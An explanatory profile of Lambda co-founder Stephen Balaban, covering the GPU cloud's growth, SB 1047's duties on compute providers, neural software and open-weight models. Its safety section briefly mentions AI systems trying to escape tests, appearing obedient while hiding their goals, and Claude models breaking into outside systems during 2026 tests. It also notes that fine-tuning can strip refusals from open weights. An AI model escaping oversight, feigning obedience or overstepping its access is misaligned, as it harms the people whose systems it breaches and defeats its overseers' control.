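# Stephen Balaban of Lambda on AI Regulation, Open Models and Access to Compute

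## Balaban and Lambda: from face recognition to a GPU cloud

Stephen Balaban is a machine learning engineer and a co-founder of Lambda, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. He was its chief executive until May 2026 and has been its chief technology officer since. Lambda buys specialised chips in bulk and runs them in data centres. Its customers range from lone researchers to Microsoft, and include Nvidia, which makes the chips.

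Balaban's views on AI regulation matter partly because it can affect his company. Chips are expensive and kept at fixed locations, which makes them easier to regulate than software that crosses borders in seconds, so legislators who want some control over AI tend to look at whoever owns the chips. A law can require a company like Lambda to identify its customers, which could change how people sign up for its public cloud. Robert Brooks IV, Lambda's chief commercial officer, told the technology podcast The Deep View in 2026 that anyone with a credit card can sign up and start using Nvidia chips. A law can also impose duties on customers who train very large models, which can affect what they order from Lambda.

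### What Lambda rents out

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic for a huge number of pixels at once. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, also requires simple arithmetic in bulk. To run one, a computer has to multiply and add a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a GPU can do many of these calculations in parallel.

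People in the field call this capacity "compute". They measure the computation that went into a model in operations and the speed of a machine in operations per second, though they often just count chips.

Training builds a model by repeatedly running examples through a network and adjusting its parameters until the output improves. In *Lambda*, a profile for the firm Contrary Research, Lekhi (2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on 25,000 Nvidia GPUs over 90 to 100 days. Inference is running the finished model for users. In May 2025, Lambda's revenue was shifting from 80% training to mostly inference, according to TBPN Digest's *Lambda CEO Stephen Balaban* (2025), an automated summary of an interview he gave to a technology talk show. Rules on building large models and rules on running them would therefore affect different parts of Lambda's business.

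A developer can keep a model's parameters on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The download may be free, but few people own the GPUs needed to run a large model. Others can rent GPUs by the hour from a cloud company.

Lambda is a neocloud, a cloud company that specialises in renting out GPUs for AI, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing of every kind. Lambda's best-known rival is CoreWeave. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives the example of an Nvidia H100 that costs Lambda $30,000 and rents for $2.49 an hour. If customers use it 80% of the time, it brings in about $17,000 a year. At that rate, the chip takes around 21 months to earn back its price, before Lambda has paid for electricity, cooling, staff or interest. More idle time would lengthen that period, and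 Nvidia brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months.

### Face recognition and DreamScope

Balaban double-majored in computer science and economics at the University of Michigan and graduated in 2011. His interest in AI began with William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, according to the notes for Future Nexus' podcast interview *Powering the AI revolution from DeepDream to Dall-E* (2023). He then became the first engineering hire at Perceptio, a start-up whose face recognition networks ran on the iPhone's GPU without a server. Apple later bought the company.

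Sources give conflicting dates for this part of Balaban's life. The Next Platform, a trade publication on computing hardware that interviewed both founders, dates his hiring to late 2012, Apple's purchase to August 2013 and Lambda's founding to a few months after that. Lekhi dates the purchase to 2015. Balaban told Investment Reports (2026) that he started Lambda in 2012 "as a face and image recognition company", and Lambda also gives 2012 as its founding year.

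His co-founder was his twin brother, Michael. Their first project, a contact-book app called HeadsUp, turned into a face recognition service after Facebook bought Face.com in June 2012. Programmers had built Face.com's face recognition into their own apps, and more than 45,000 developers lost access when Facebook shut it down. Lambda released a replacement that returned results in the same format and was free at first. By Lekhi's account, within a year it had over 1,000 active developers and was handling more than 5 million requests a month. Sacra recalls that the service caused controversy because developers could use it with Google Glass, Google's camera-equipped spectacles, to pick a particular face out of a crowd.

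Balaban was also doing research. He has published work on face recognition, and Lambda (2026) says his papers have appeared at venues including NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and SPIE, the optics society. He told Investment Reports that part of his job in the early years was to read the newest papers. These included the 2012 AlexNet paper, an early demonstration that Nvidia GPUs could train a network to recognise images, and Alex Graves's 2013 work on networks that generate text and handwriting. Balaban says Graves's work led him to expect that such models would handle all kinds of sequences, and that the idea then took about ten years to spread. He gave this account in 2026, and hindsight may have made his early expectation seem clearer than it was.

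Face recognition did not pay well enough. The company added a consulting business "to stay alive", as he put it, and in 2015 launched DreamScope, an app that repainted a user's photograph in the style of a famous artist. The technique came from a research paper published that year. The brothers ran a website and an iPhone app on one rented GPU server and posted a link on Reddit. Michael Balaban told The Next Platform that 30,000 people a day were signing up at the peak.

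### The $60,000 machines

Each new user needed GPU time, which Lambda rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The bill reached $40,000 a month, and the founders expected to run out of money within two or three months. They looked into what Amazon was renting them and concluded that it was ordinary hardware. They could build the same capacity themselves for $60,000.

A 2026 episode of the MAD Podcast has a chapter on a "$60K bet". Michael Balaban gave that figure in the Next Platform interview, which the brothers did when Lambda had nearly 30 employees. He said the machines would pay for themselves in a month and a half, which is $60,000 divided by the $40,000 monthly AWS bill. The true period was probably a little longer, since AWS still ran the front end of the app and the bill fell by 95%. The calculation also leaves out space and electricity, which were the hard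 part. Commercial data centre space cost too much, so the machines went into the mansion of a friend who had plenty of power. "Bet" may be too strong a word. Michael Balaban called it "a very clear return on investment", although he added that times and hardware had changed since.

By the end of 2016 the brothers had noticed that other AI developers were also using up their money on AWS. They dropped the app business and started selling computers, at first through Amazon's online store. In 2017 Lambda released the Lambda Quad, a workstation with four GPUs, and the Lambda Blade, a server, which Lambda says were priced under $20,000. Universities were early buyers. Stephen Balaban told The Next Platform that Lambda had sold to 47 of the 50 research universities with the largest endowments.

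Lambda opened its GPU cloud to customers in 2018, after running one internally for DreamScope. The brothers thought they could undercut Amazon through both hardware prices and data centre design. Michael Balaban argued that Amazon had designed its data centres around online shopping, where an hour's outage can be very expensive, and so it paid for layers of backup equipment. A researcher whose training run takes three days can tolerate losing an hour, so a data centre for AI could use less backup equipment. It could also fit more power and cooling into each rack.

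The cloud eventually replaced Lambda's other businesses. Lambda began to focus on it in 2021, after an investment from Gradient Ventures, Google's AI fund, and made its first large GPU deployment in 2022. In August 2025 it stopped selling workstations and servers. Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda* (2026) argues that it did so because GPUs had become too scarce and valuable to sell when Lambda could rent them out by the hour. A month later it also stopped selling access to ready-made models. The end of hardware sales matters for regulation because a company can cut off a customer who rents its servers but has little say in what a buyer does with them.

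### Growth and finances

Lambda is private, and most of its figures are outside estimates or numbers that investors and journalists have passed on. In the table, revenue for 2022 to 2024 comes from Lekhi, and later revenue and all valuations come from Sacra.

| Year | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $20 million | – |
| 2023 | $250 million | $205 million (March) |
| 2024 | $425 million | $1.5 billion (February) |
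| 2025 | about $700 million (estimate) | $2.5 billion (February), $5.9 billion (November) |
| 2026 | above $1.5 billion (company forecast) | $12 billion or more (under discussion in August) |

The forecast deserves some caution because, according to Sacra, Lambda had expected close to $600 million for 2024 before it told investors to expect about $400 million. In July 2024, *From startup to $1.2B with Lambda’s Stephen Balaban* (Biewald, 2024) gave revenue as $400 million. Five months of the year remained, so this was presumably a projection or an annual rate.

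Sacra's estimate of $700 million for 2025 is also hard to reconcile with its other numbers. Lambda took in a little over $250 million in the first half of the year, so it would have needed about $75 million a month in the second half to reach that total. That is an annual rate of $900 million, but Sacra puts the annual rate in December at about $760 million. A total nearer $600 million would fit better. With either total, the company had grown enormously since 2022.

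On 18 November 2025 Lambda (2025) announced that it had raised over $1.5 billion from investors. TWG Global, the holding company of Thomas Tull and Mark Walter, led the round. According to TBPN Digest's *Lambda Labs CEO Stephen Balaban on raising $1.5B equity round* (2025), Balaban had deliberately kept debt low because he believed that most of the value in an exponential build-out comes in its last stages and a company has to survive to collect it. Lambda's borrowing has still grown. Sacra now counts about $2.9 billion across several debt facilities, and the GPUs that secure the debt lose value with each new generation.

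Lambda aims to have 3 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. Data centre companies measure their capacity in electrical power because power limits how many chips they can run. Sacra reports that Lambda's Kansas City site has 24 megawatts for a little over 10,000 GPUs, or roughly 2.4 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 3 gigawatts would run about 1.25 million GPUs, in line with Lambda's aim of more than a million by the end of the decade. Reaching 3 gigawatts would take 125 sites the size of Kansas City. A 350-megawatt data centre that the company Hut 8 is developing for Lambda in Texas would provide a bit more than a tenth of the target.

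Nvidia sells Lambda its chips, owns a share of the company and rents back 18,000 of the GPUs under agreements worth $1.5 billion in all. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*, points out that Nvidia has repeated the arrangement across the sector, and that investors disagree about how much of the resulting demand is real. Lambda also has another large customer in Microsoft, with which it announced a multibillion-dollar agreement in November 2025. In September 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) relayed reports from unnamed sources of a contract with the AI developer Anthropic; neither company had announced it. In the November 2025 interview, Balaban had described Lambda's spread of customers as an advantage over rivals that depend on a few. If the Anthropic report is right, that contract alone is worth more than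 twenty times the revenue Lambda forecasts for 2026, and Lambda now differs much less from those rivals.

Balaban has a clear commercial interest. Lambda earns more when more people train and run models, and a rule that slowed either would probably reduce its sales. That is a good reason to ask for evidence when he argues for more compute or plays down a danger, but it doesn't affect whether the evidence supports him.

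On 5 May 2026 Lambda named Michel Combes, who previously ran the telecoms companies Sprint and Alcatel-Lucent, as chief executive. His task is to raise capital and build data centres. John Donovan, a former head of AT&T's communications business, became chairman of the board, and Michael Balaban became chief product officer. Bloomberg's *AI Cloud Provider Lambda Taps Former Sprint CEO as New Leader* (2026) described a management overhaul, while Lambda called the appointments part of a planned expansion of its leadership after the November funding round. Stephen Balaban remained in charge of technology strategy and product vision. He spoke publicly as head of the company until that date and has spoken as its chief technologist since.

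## California's SB 1047 and what it asked of GPU clouds, 2024

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models that also put duties on companies renting out the GPUs to train them. Balaban appears to have made no public statement about it. His interview with Biewald came out on 25 July, while the bill was before the Assembly. Its published notes mention Lambda's growth, the future of GPUs and the effect of data centres on the power grid, but not the bill. That September an *Open Letter* urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. The 228 signatories include two Nvidia employees but no one from Lambda, Balaban included.

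Lambda is also absent from the dozens of registered supporters and opponents listed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing. Lambda sells compute, so it had obvious reasons to dislike the bill, but those reasons are not evidence that Balaban opposed it. The bill's text does indicate what Lambda would have had to do.

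### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, dealt with how developers build the largest models, while most state AI laws of the time dealt with what AI systems produce. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites Utah, which required generative AI to disclose that it was synthetic, and Colorado, which required companies to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud compute, so the prices that companies like Lambda charge would have helped decide which models the law covered. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a training run achieves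 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million GPU-hours, which cost roughly $173 million at $2.49 an hour. At that price, any model over the operations threshold would also have been over the cost threshold. Below about $1.44 an hour, a model could have passed 10^26 operations without being covered.

In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the compute needed for the bill to cover them. The bill also covered some fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could only rise with inflation.

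Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol that described its tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, the developer also needed a yearly outside audit. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

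### What a cluster operator had to do

SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to find out who their customers were, as banks must under know-your-customer rules. The duty applied when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. The operator then needed written procedures to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and check again before each further use on that scale. It had to log IP addresses and access times, and keep records of its compliance for seven years in case the Attorney General asked for them. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

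The bill did not require an operator to turn a customer away, inspect a model or alert the state. A cloud company already collects much of this information when it takes a credit card, and a customer who spends $100 million on compute normally negotiates a contract. The civil penalties for operators were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. Renting out 100,000 GPUs at $2.49 an hour each brings in $50,000 in about 12 minutes. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

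The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged Assembly members to vote no, arguing that these duties invaded customers' privacy and would drive customers to clouds outside the United States. It quoted an old version of the bill that required operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. Legislators had by then changed the word to "train", which describes far fewer customers. After June, they also added a provision letting operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of a named person's.

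The shutdown duty is harder to dismiss because it depended on how much compute a customer used, so it could also have applied to a company that only ran finished models. Such a company might have millions of users, and would have known that its supplier had to keep a way to switch it off. Lambda was getting a growing share of its revenue from inference customers of this kind. But any cloud company can already disconnect its own servers, so the bill would mostly have required Lambda to keep and document an ability it had.

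The Commerce Department had proposed a related federal rule in January 2024. It would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The California duties also applied to domestic customers, but only above a certain size.

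The bill would have interfered more with Lambda's business as it stood in June, when it still required cluster operators to publish a transparent and uniform price schedule and prohibited unlawful discrimination in price or access. A neocloud that negotiates its biggest deals individually would have had to explain why one customer paid less than another. The legislature dropped these provisions before the final vote.

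### How large a cluster had to be

The duties applied only to operators of a "computing cluster", which the bill defined as a set of machines that could be used for training AI, were connected by a data centre network of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. At 10^15 operations per second each, 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold. Running at full speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

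The table treats every GPU as an H100 and assumes that training achieves 40% of the theoretical speed.

| Cluster | GPUs | Share of the bill's threshold | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda's largest self-service clusters | about 4,000 | 4% | 2 years |
| Lambda's Kansas City site | about 10,000 | 10% | 9.5 months |
| Smallest cluster under the bill | 100,000 | 100% | 29 days |
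| A one-gigawatt site | about 1,000,000 | 1,000% | 3 days |

The last row uses the figure of roughly one kilowatt per GPU that Balaban gave Investment Reports. At Kansas City's 2.4 kilowatts per GPU, a gigawatt would run only about 400,000 GPUs, still four times the threshold. At that rate, the 350-megawatt site in Texas would hold about 145,000, also above the threshold.

In 2024 Lambda was probably too small for the bill to affect it as an operator. If all of that year's $425 million in revenue had come from H100s earning $17,000 each, the company would have had about 25,000 of them, a quarter of the threshold even if they were all on a single network. This estimate is crude, because Lambda also sold hardware and rented out older chips at lower prices, but it would have to be too low by a factor of four to change the conclusion. Lambda's size might explain why Balaban did not join the argument,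 although that is a guess.

The self-service clusters also don't show how large a cluster Lambda can build. It sets up private clusters for single customers, and Nvidia alone rents 18,000 GPUs from it. Under the bill's networking condition, fast links between buildings might have made several small clusters count as one large one, while an operator might have split a big site into separate networks to stay below the threshold.

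Numerical precision could have made an even bigger difference. A chip can do more operations per second if it uses fewer bits for each number, and the bill did not specify how many bits to count. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would have halved the threshold to 50,000 chips. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips can do around 10^16 operations per second with 4-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them would have been enough, and a site the size of the one in Kansas City could have qualified. A regulator or court would have had to decide whether to use the fastest rating on a chip's data sheet or the rating for the arithmetic that developers use in training.

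### Opponents, replies and amendments

Open-weight models raised the hardest liability question, because a developer can't take a model back once other people have downloaded it. The California Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to holding an engine designer responsible for any dangerous car that someone later built around the engine. The Chamber gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on data about weapons of mass destruction. Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener jointly with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations that work on open models, supporting his goals but asking for changes to protect open-source developers. Brooks (2024), who was head of public policy at the image-model publisher Stability AI, warned in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill might unintentionally suppress open releases.

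Part of this concern was about the shutdown duty, which critics feared would make developers build a "kill switch" into models that other people had downloaded. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that developers only needed to be able to shut down models they controlled. The June text did not fully limit the duty in this way. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, correctly pointed out that the words "controlled by a developer" applied to modified copies and not to the original model. The final text includes the missing words.

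The amendments did less about harm from modified models. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after other people had fine-tuned it. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of that training data. Under the bill, responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned a model only once they had used 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute threshold for a "covered" model.

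The Chamber still overstated its case. The final bill required reasonable care, so a developer who had tested for misuse and taken sensible precautions would have had a defence. Read literally, its definition of a modified copy also included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications that worried opponents most. This was probably a drafting error, because other clauses required developers to test for the effects of later changes. Open developers had good reason to remain worried, because the bill prohibited release while an unreasonable risk remained and they have few ways to reduce a risk after release.

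Opponents also called the bill vague. The version that Andreessen Horowitz criticised required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The only guidance was that this did not mean full or practical certainty. A senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which the firm thought would lead lawyers to list every conceivable risk. Legislators changed both provisions in August. The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that an ordinary statement of compliance replaced the sworn certificate. "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, replaced "reasonable assurance", and the final text listed factors for judging it, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of its peers.

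That did not satisfy the Chamber, which questioned whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out misuse by someone else. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, raised a different objection when he signed the *Open Letter*. He expected developers to copy one another's safety practices because that would be safest in court, and thought this would hold back new methods. The comparison with peers lends his argument some support, though the rigour of a developer's own investigation also mattered under the bill.

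The dispute about start-ups was largely about the thresholds. The start-up investor Y Combinator wrote a letter against the bill that over 140 tech companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andreessen Horowitz said that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost. Wiener replied that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, and so exempted most smaller start-ups, according to Fortune (2024).

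Legislators had added the $10 million minimum in August, after the firm's letter. The change nominally answered the objection but would have had little effect at first. At $2.49 an hour per H100, 3×10^25 operations would cost about $21 million even at the chip's full theoretical speed, so anyone who reached the compute threshold would already have spent more than the minimum.

Andreessen Horowitz was also wrong about the fine-tuning rule. It said that at least three existing models exceeded 3×10^25 operations, but that was the compute used to train them from scratch. The rule counted only compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, and no model was. The firm made a stronger argument when it pointed out that training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, it would grow from a tenth of the main threshold to the full threshold in about 20 months.

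### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. The Chamber had made a similar criticism of the thresholds. A compute threshold misses dangerous models that are cheap to train, but developers can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.

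Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025. The narrow version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed protected whistleblowers and created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also included. The committee received no timely opposition. Legislators expanded the bill before passing it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the $100 million cost test with a revenue test. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold have to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory outside audit and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also leaves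 out the duties on cluster operators, so Lambda does not have to identify customers or assess their plans. Lambda would have duties as a developer only if it trained a model of that size itself.

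## Open models, AI safety and power rules, 2025

Balaban said much more about AI in 2025 than he had during the dispute over SB 1047. He appeared twice on TBPN, a daily technology talk show, in May and on the day Lambda announced its November funding round. In September he was a guest on a podcast by the investment firm ARK Invest, *Building The Neural Software Future With Stephen Balaban* (2025). The hosts mostly asked about business, and his comments on regulation were about electricity rather than models.

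### Software without code

Balaban told TBPN in May 2025 that chatbots were good at writing any program that fit in a single file but still introduced subtle errors into large code bases. He was completely confident that this would change within a couple of years. He said a company could then generate 500 versions of a program, have another model rate them, and launch one of the best five, a process he called "a function that goes from cash into software".

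Balaban expects AI to make programs unnecessary by doing their work itself. He gave the example of asking ChatGPT to act as a calculator or a spreadsheet, drawing the interface in text characters and working out the logic itself. He calls this neural software. According to ARK Invest's episode notes, he thinks it will eventually replace nearly all traditional software, and Lambda's "secret mission" is to bring that about.

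An ordinary spreadsheet adds up a column by following instructions a programmer wrote, and it follows the same ones every time. A neural spreadsheet has no such instructions. The network takes in the user's request and the table so far as tokens, then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one and repeats the process until the new table is complete, so the total at the bottom is whatever the network's training made likely. Systems usually pick with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Always picking the most likely token would make the answers more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

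Small error rates add up quickly. If a network gets each cell right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get every cell in a 1,000-cell table right only 37% of the time.

Balaban likes this looseness. He told TBPN that ordinary code is brittle because one missing semicolon can stop it from compiling, while neural software is "squishy" and "it's not really possible to have a bug", only a misunderstanding or a bad prompt. This is mostly a matter of definition. If a payroll table shows the wrong total, people get the wrong pay, whatever the error is called. A missing semicolon is also one of the least harmful programming mistakes, because the compiler rejects the program before anyone can use it, whereas a neural spreadsheet that made a mistake would still produce a plausible table.

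In *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 19 2026 Transcript* (2026), Stephen Wolfram accepted that some people only need a result that looks roughly right, but argued that anyone who builds a large system on a component may need to understand what that component computes. His company sells a programming language for that purpose, so he too has a commercial interest in the argument.

Neural software would also use far more computing than conventional software. A typical model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to write a single token of a column's total. A processor could add up the column directly in a few operations. That makes neural software a poor replacement for accounting programs, although it could suit jobs whose rules nobody can write down, such as working out what a customer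 wants from a rambling email. If it did replace nearly all conventional software, demand for Lambda's GPUs would be enormous.

According to ARK Invest, Balaban thinks checks and balances like those on financial approvals could manage hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that models produce. In a well-run company, the employee who requests a payment can't also approve it, and a larger payment needs a more senior signature. With neural software, a second network or a person could similarly review an action before it takes effect. If the first network makes a mistake in one action out of 100 and the reviewer misses one mistake in 20, one action in 2,000 goes wrong.

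That figure holds only if the reviewer is equally good at catching every kind of mistake. Two copies of one model will tend to have the same blind spots, and human reviewers get used to approving things. Balaban may be an example himself, since TBPN Digest reports that he said in November he now acts on strategic advice from the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok. Financial controls also depend on exact records, which let an auditor add up the ledger again and get the same total. A neural ledger would need ordinary software to check it, so some ordinary software would probably survive.

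The researcher known as davidad, who until recently ran the British research programme Safeguarded AI, worked on nearly the opposite plan. He explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that the programme would treat an unsafe AI "kind of like uranium" and keep it inside a containment system. Only software and small single-purpose networks would come out, each with a proof that someone could verify before using it. Users would lose much of the flexibility that attracts Balaban, but they would know in advance that certain errors could not happen.

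### Safety as the new cybersecurity

Balaban sees AI safety and alignment as the cybersecurity of the future, according to notes from ARK Invest. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The notes don't give his reasons, but a fairly natural reading is that he expects AI safety to become continuing work, as cybersecurity is. Companies accept that their networks have flaws and pay specialists to keep finding and fixing them. If AI safety develops in the same way, it becomes a large industry and a normal cost of business, and developers can keep building AI before the problem is solved. In May he had mentioned safety only when retelling a joke about an Anthropic model that calls the FBI when a user asks it to convert code to a rival framework.

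The comparison works well for some problems. Someone who tricks a model into ignoring its instructions or steals its parameters is an attacker in the ordinary sense, and better access controls can help.

It works less well when the trouble comes from the system's own aims. Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, pointed out on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI tries to escape during a test, nobody can search the code for the line that made it do so. The behaviour came from training. An engineer who patches ordinary software can check that the faulty line has gone. Developers can train an AI further until it behaves well in tests, but if they can't inspect its goals, it may only appear obedient, a worry also raised on the podcast.

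Security work also relies on recovery. A company that loses data to hackers can restore its backups, change its passwords and learn from the attack. Most AI failures will probably be recoverable too, but the ones that worry safety researchers most would not be. A very capable system that seized control of infrastructure, or helped someone release an engineered virus, could do damage that nobody could repair, however much they learned from it. Esben Kran, a guest on the Future of Life Institute's *AGI Security*, also thinks that traditional cybersecurity won't be enough for artificial general intelligence, and he discusses malware that adapts.

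The best reply on Balaban's side is that security specialists stopped trusting insiders long ago. A bank can't read its employees' minds, so it limits what each of them can do, keeps logs and requires two people for large transactions. Similar controls, including the approvals Balaban proposed for neural software, could contain an AI whose aims nobody knows. They help whether a dangerous action starts with a hacker or with the model. Claude models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, and Anthropic said the causes included a misconfigured network and the models' own recklessness. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues more broadly in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* that cybersecurity is the key to a future that favours defenders.

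This is a good reply as long as the overseers can keep up with the system. A bank's controls work partly because a dishonest clerk is about as clever as the auditor and fears prison. An AI that could find holes in its controls faster than people could close them would not have these limits. Balaban's analogy therefore fits much of the daily work on AI safety, but it is no reason to think the worst failures can be repaired.

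### Open models: words and conduct

Balaban appears to have made no direct argument for open-weight models. He came closest in May, when he described his test for the chips of any company that wants to compete with Nvidia. A customer has to be able to download almost any model from Hugging Face, where developers publish open models, then run it, train it, fine-tune it and come back to buy more. He evidently regards open models as a normal part of his customers' work, but he was not discussing whether developers should publish their next model.

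Lambda's staff have been more direct. Robert Brooks, then its vice-president of revenue, told the technology channel theCUBE in early 2025 that models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that open developers could catch up with proprietary ones. He said users could see how such a model reasoned, diagnose its mistakes and pay less. His example of what developers can build was a flight simulator made with Claude, a closed model, so it is evidence more about AI coding than about open weights.

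Brooks was also promoting a product. He described Lambda as an infrastructure company, an inference company and a chat company. Its inference business ran open models on Lambda's own GPUs, and customers sent requests over the internet. They didn't have to set up a server, and there was no limit on how often they could send requests. Lambda's documentation lists models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others.

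Lambda closed both the chat site and the inference service on 25 September 2025, the date of the ARK podcast. As of 20 August, the documentation still listed newer models that users of older ones should switch to. Balaban said in November that Lambda wanted to focus on the businesses where it made money and could dominate.

One customer complained on Lambda's forum (2025) that they had spent all summer building on its inference API, then got half a month's notice of its closure and a suggestion to rent a GPU instance instead. The customer added that anyone who could keep an instance busy enough to justify its cost would not have needed the API. API Evangelist's *Lambda Inference API* (2026) also describes the closure as a move towards customers running the models themselves.

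Rental prices support the customer's point. An H100 at $2.49 an hour costs about $1,800 a month, even when idle. The largest DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a customer would need at least nine of them, at about $16,000 a month. Small users may be unable to afford that, even though the model is free to download, but an inference service spreads the cost over many of them.

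The closure was probably a business decision rather than a change of mind about open models. Lambda still rents GPUs to people who use open models. But its conduct is weak evidence that it supports them on principle, because it backed them when they helped it sell compute and dropped the service when other uses of its GPUs looked better.

### The case for and against open weights

Open weights gave Lambda's customers some protection because they could switch to another host. Other companies offered open models through OpenRouter, a marketplace, although one forum user had found Lambda's speed more reliable. If OpenAI withdraws a closed model, customers can't take it to a rival host. Open weights also let developers build on one another's work. For example, Lambda's catalogue included a Meta model that DeepSeek had trained further.

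Published parameters also let outsiders study a model. Eric Ho's company Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, which requires access to the parameters. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho argues that this work can help people debug models and remove ideological biases from those trained abroad. Interpretability might also reveal whether a model's obedience is genuine, so open weights could help with the part of alignment that least resembles cybersecurity.

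The same access lets anyone remove a safeguard, for example by fine-tuning a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A developer that has published the weights can't block a user or change the model overnight, as a company that sells a closed model can.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, for example by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. This probably has a limited effect, because much of a model's hacking ability presumably comes from general programming skill, which developers want to keep. Anyone with the weights can also try training the model on the missing material.

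Defenders can also download open models and use them to find flaws before attackers do. But the case for publishing weights weakens as models become more capable, because the possible harm grows and a release cannot be undone. Once weights are published, companies that rent out GPUs are among the few that could still stop a particular user. SB 1047's identity checks would rarely have helped, since they applied only to amounts of compute far larger than it takes to fine-tune a downloaded model.

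### Electricity and who gets to build

Balaban was more specific about rules on power. He told TBPN in May that plenty of electricity was being generated and that the bottleneck was "wrapped power", meaning power inside a finished data centre with liquid cooling that runs directly to the chips. Figures from Brooks help explain the shortage. He told theCUBE that many companies had older data centres with about 5 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's new systems needed 50 to 150.

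Some of the obstacles were legal. Balaban said that a company that puts a power station next to its data centre may have to become an unregulated utility, and that not every state will allow that. He hoped the Trump administration would remove such obstacles, to "unleash the free market and let people build". Much of utility law is state law, though, so a federal administration can change only part of it.

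By the autumn he was giving power more weight. ARK Invest's notes list power infrastructure and deregulation as possibly the biggest obstacles to AI growth. In November he said Lambda aimed to supply its own power from natural gas plants behind the meter, meaning on the site that uses the electricity. TBPN Digest describes this as a practical way around utility rules that he considered largely fixed. His main reason for on-site gas was speed, since a region can have spare power and still take a long time to connect a large new customer.

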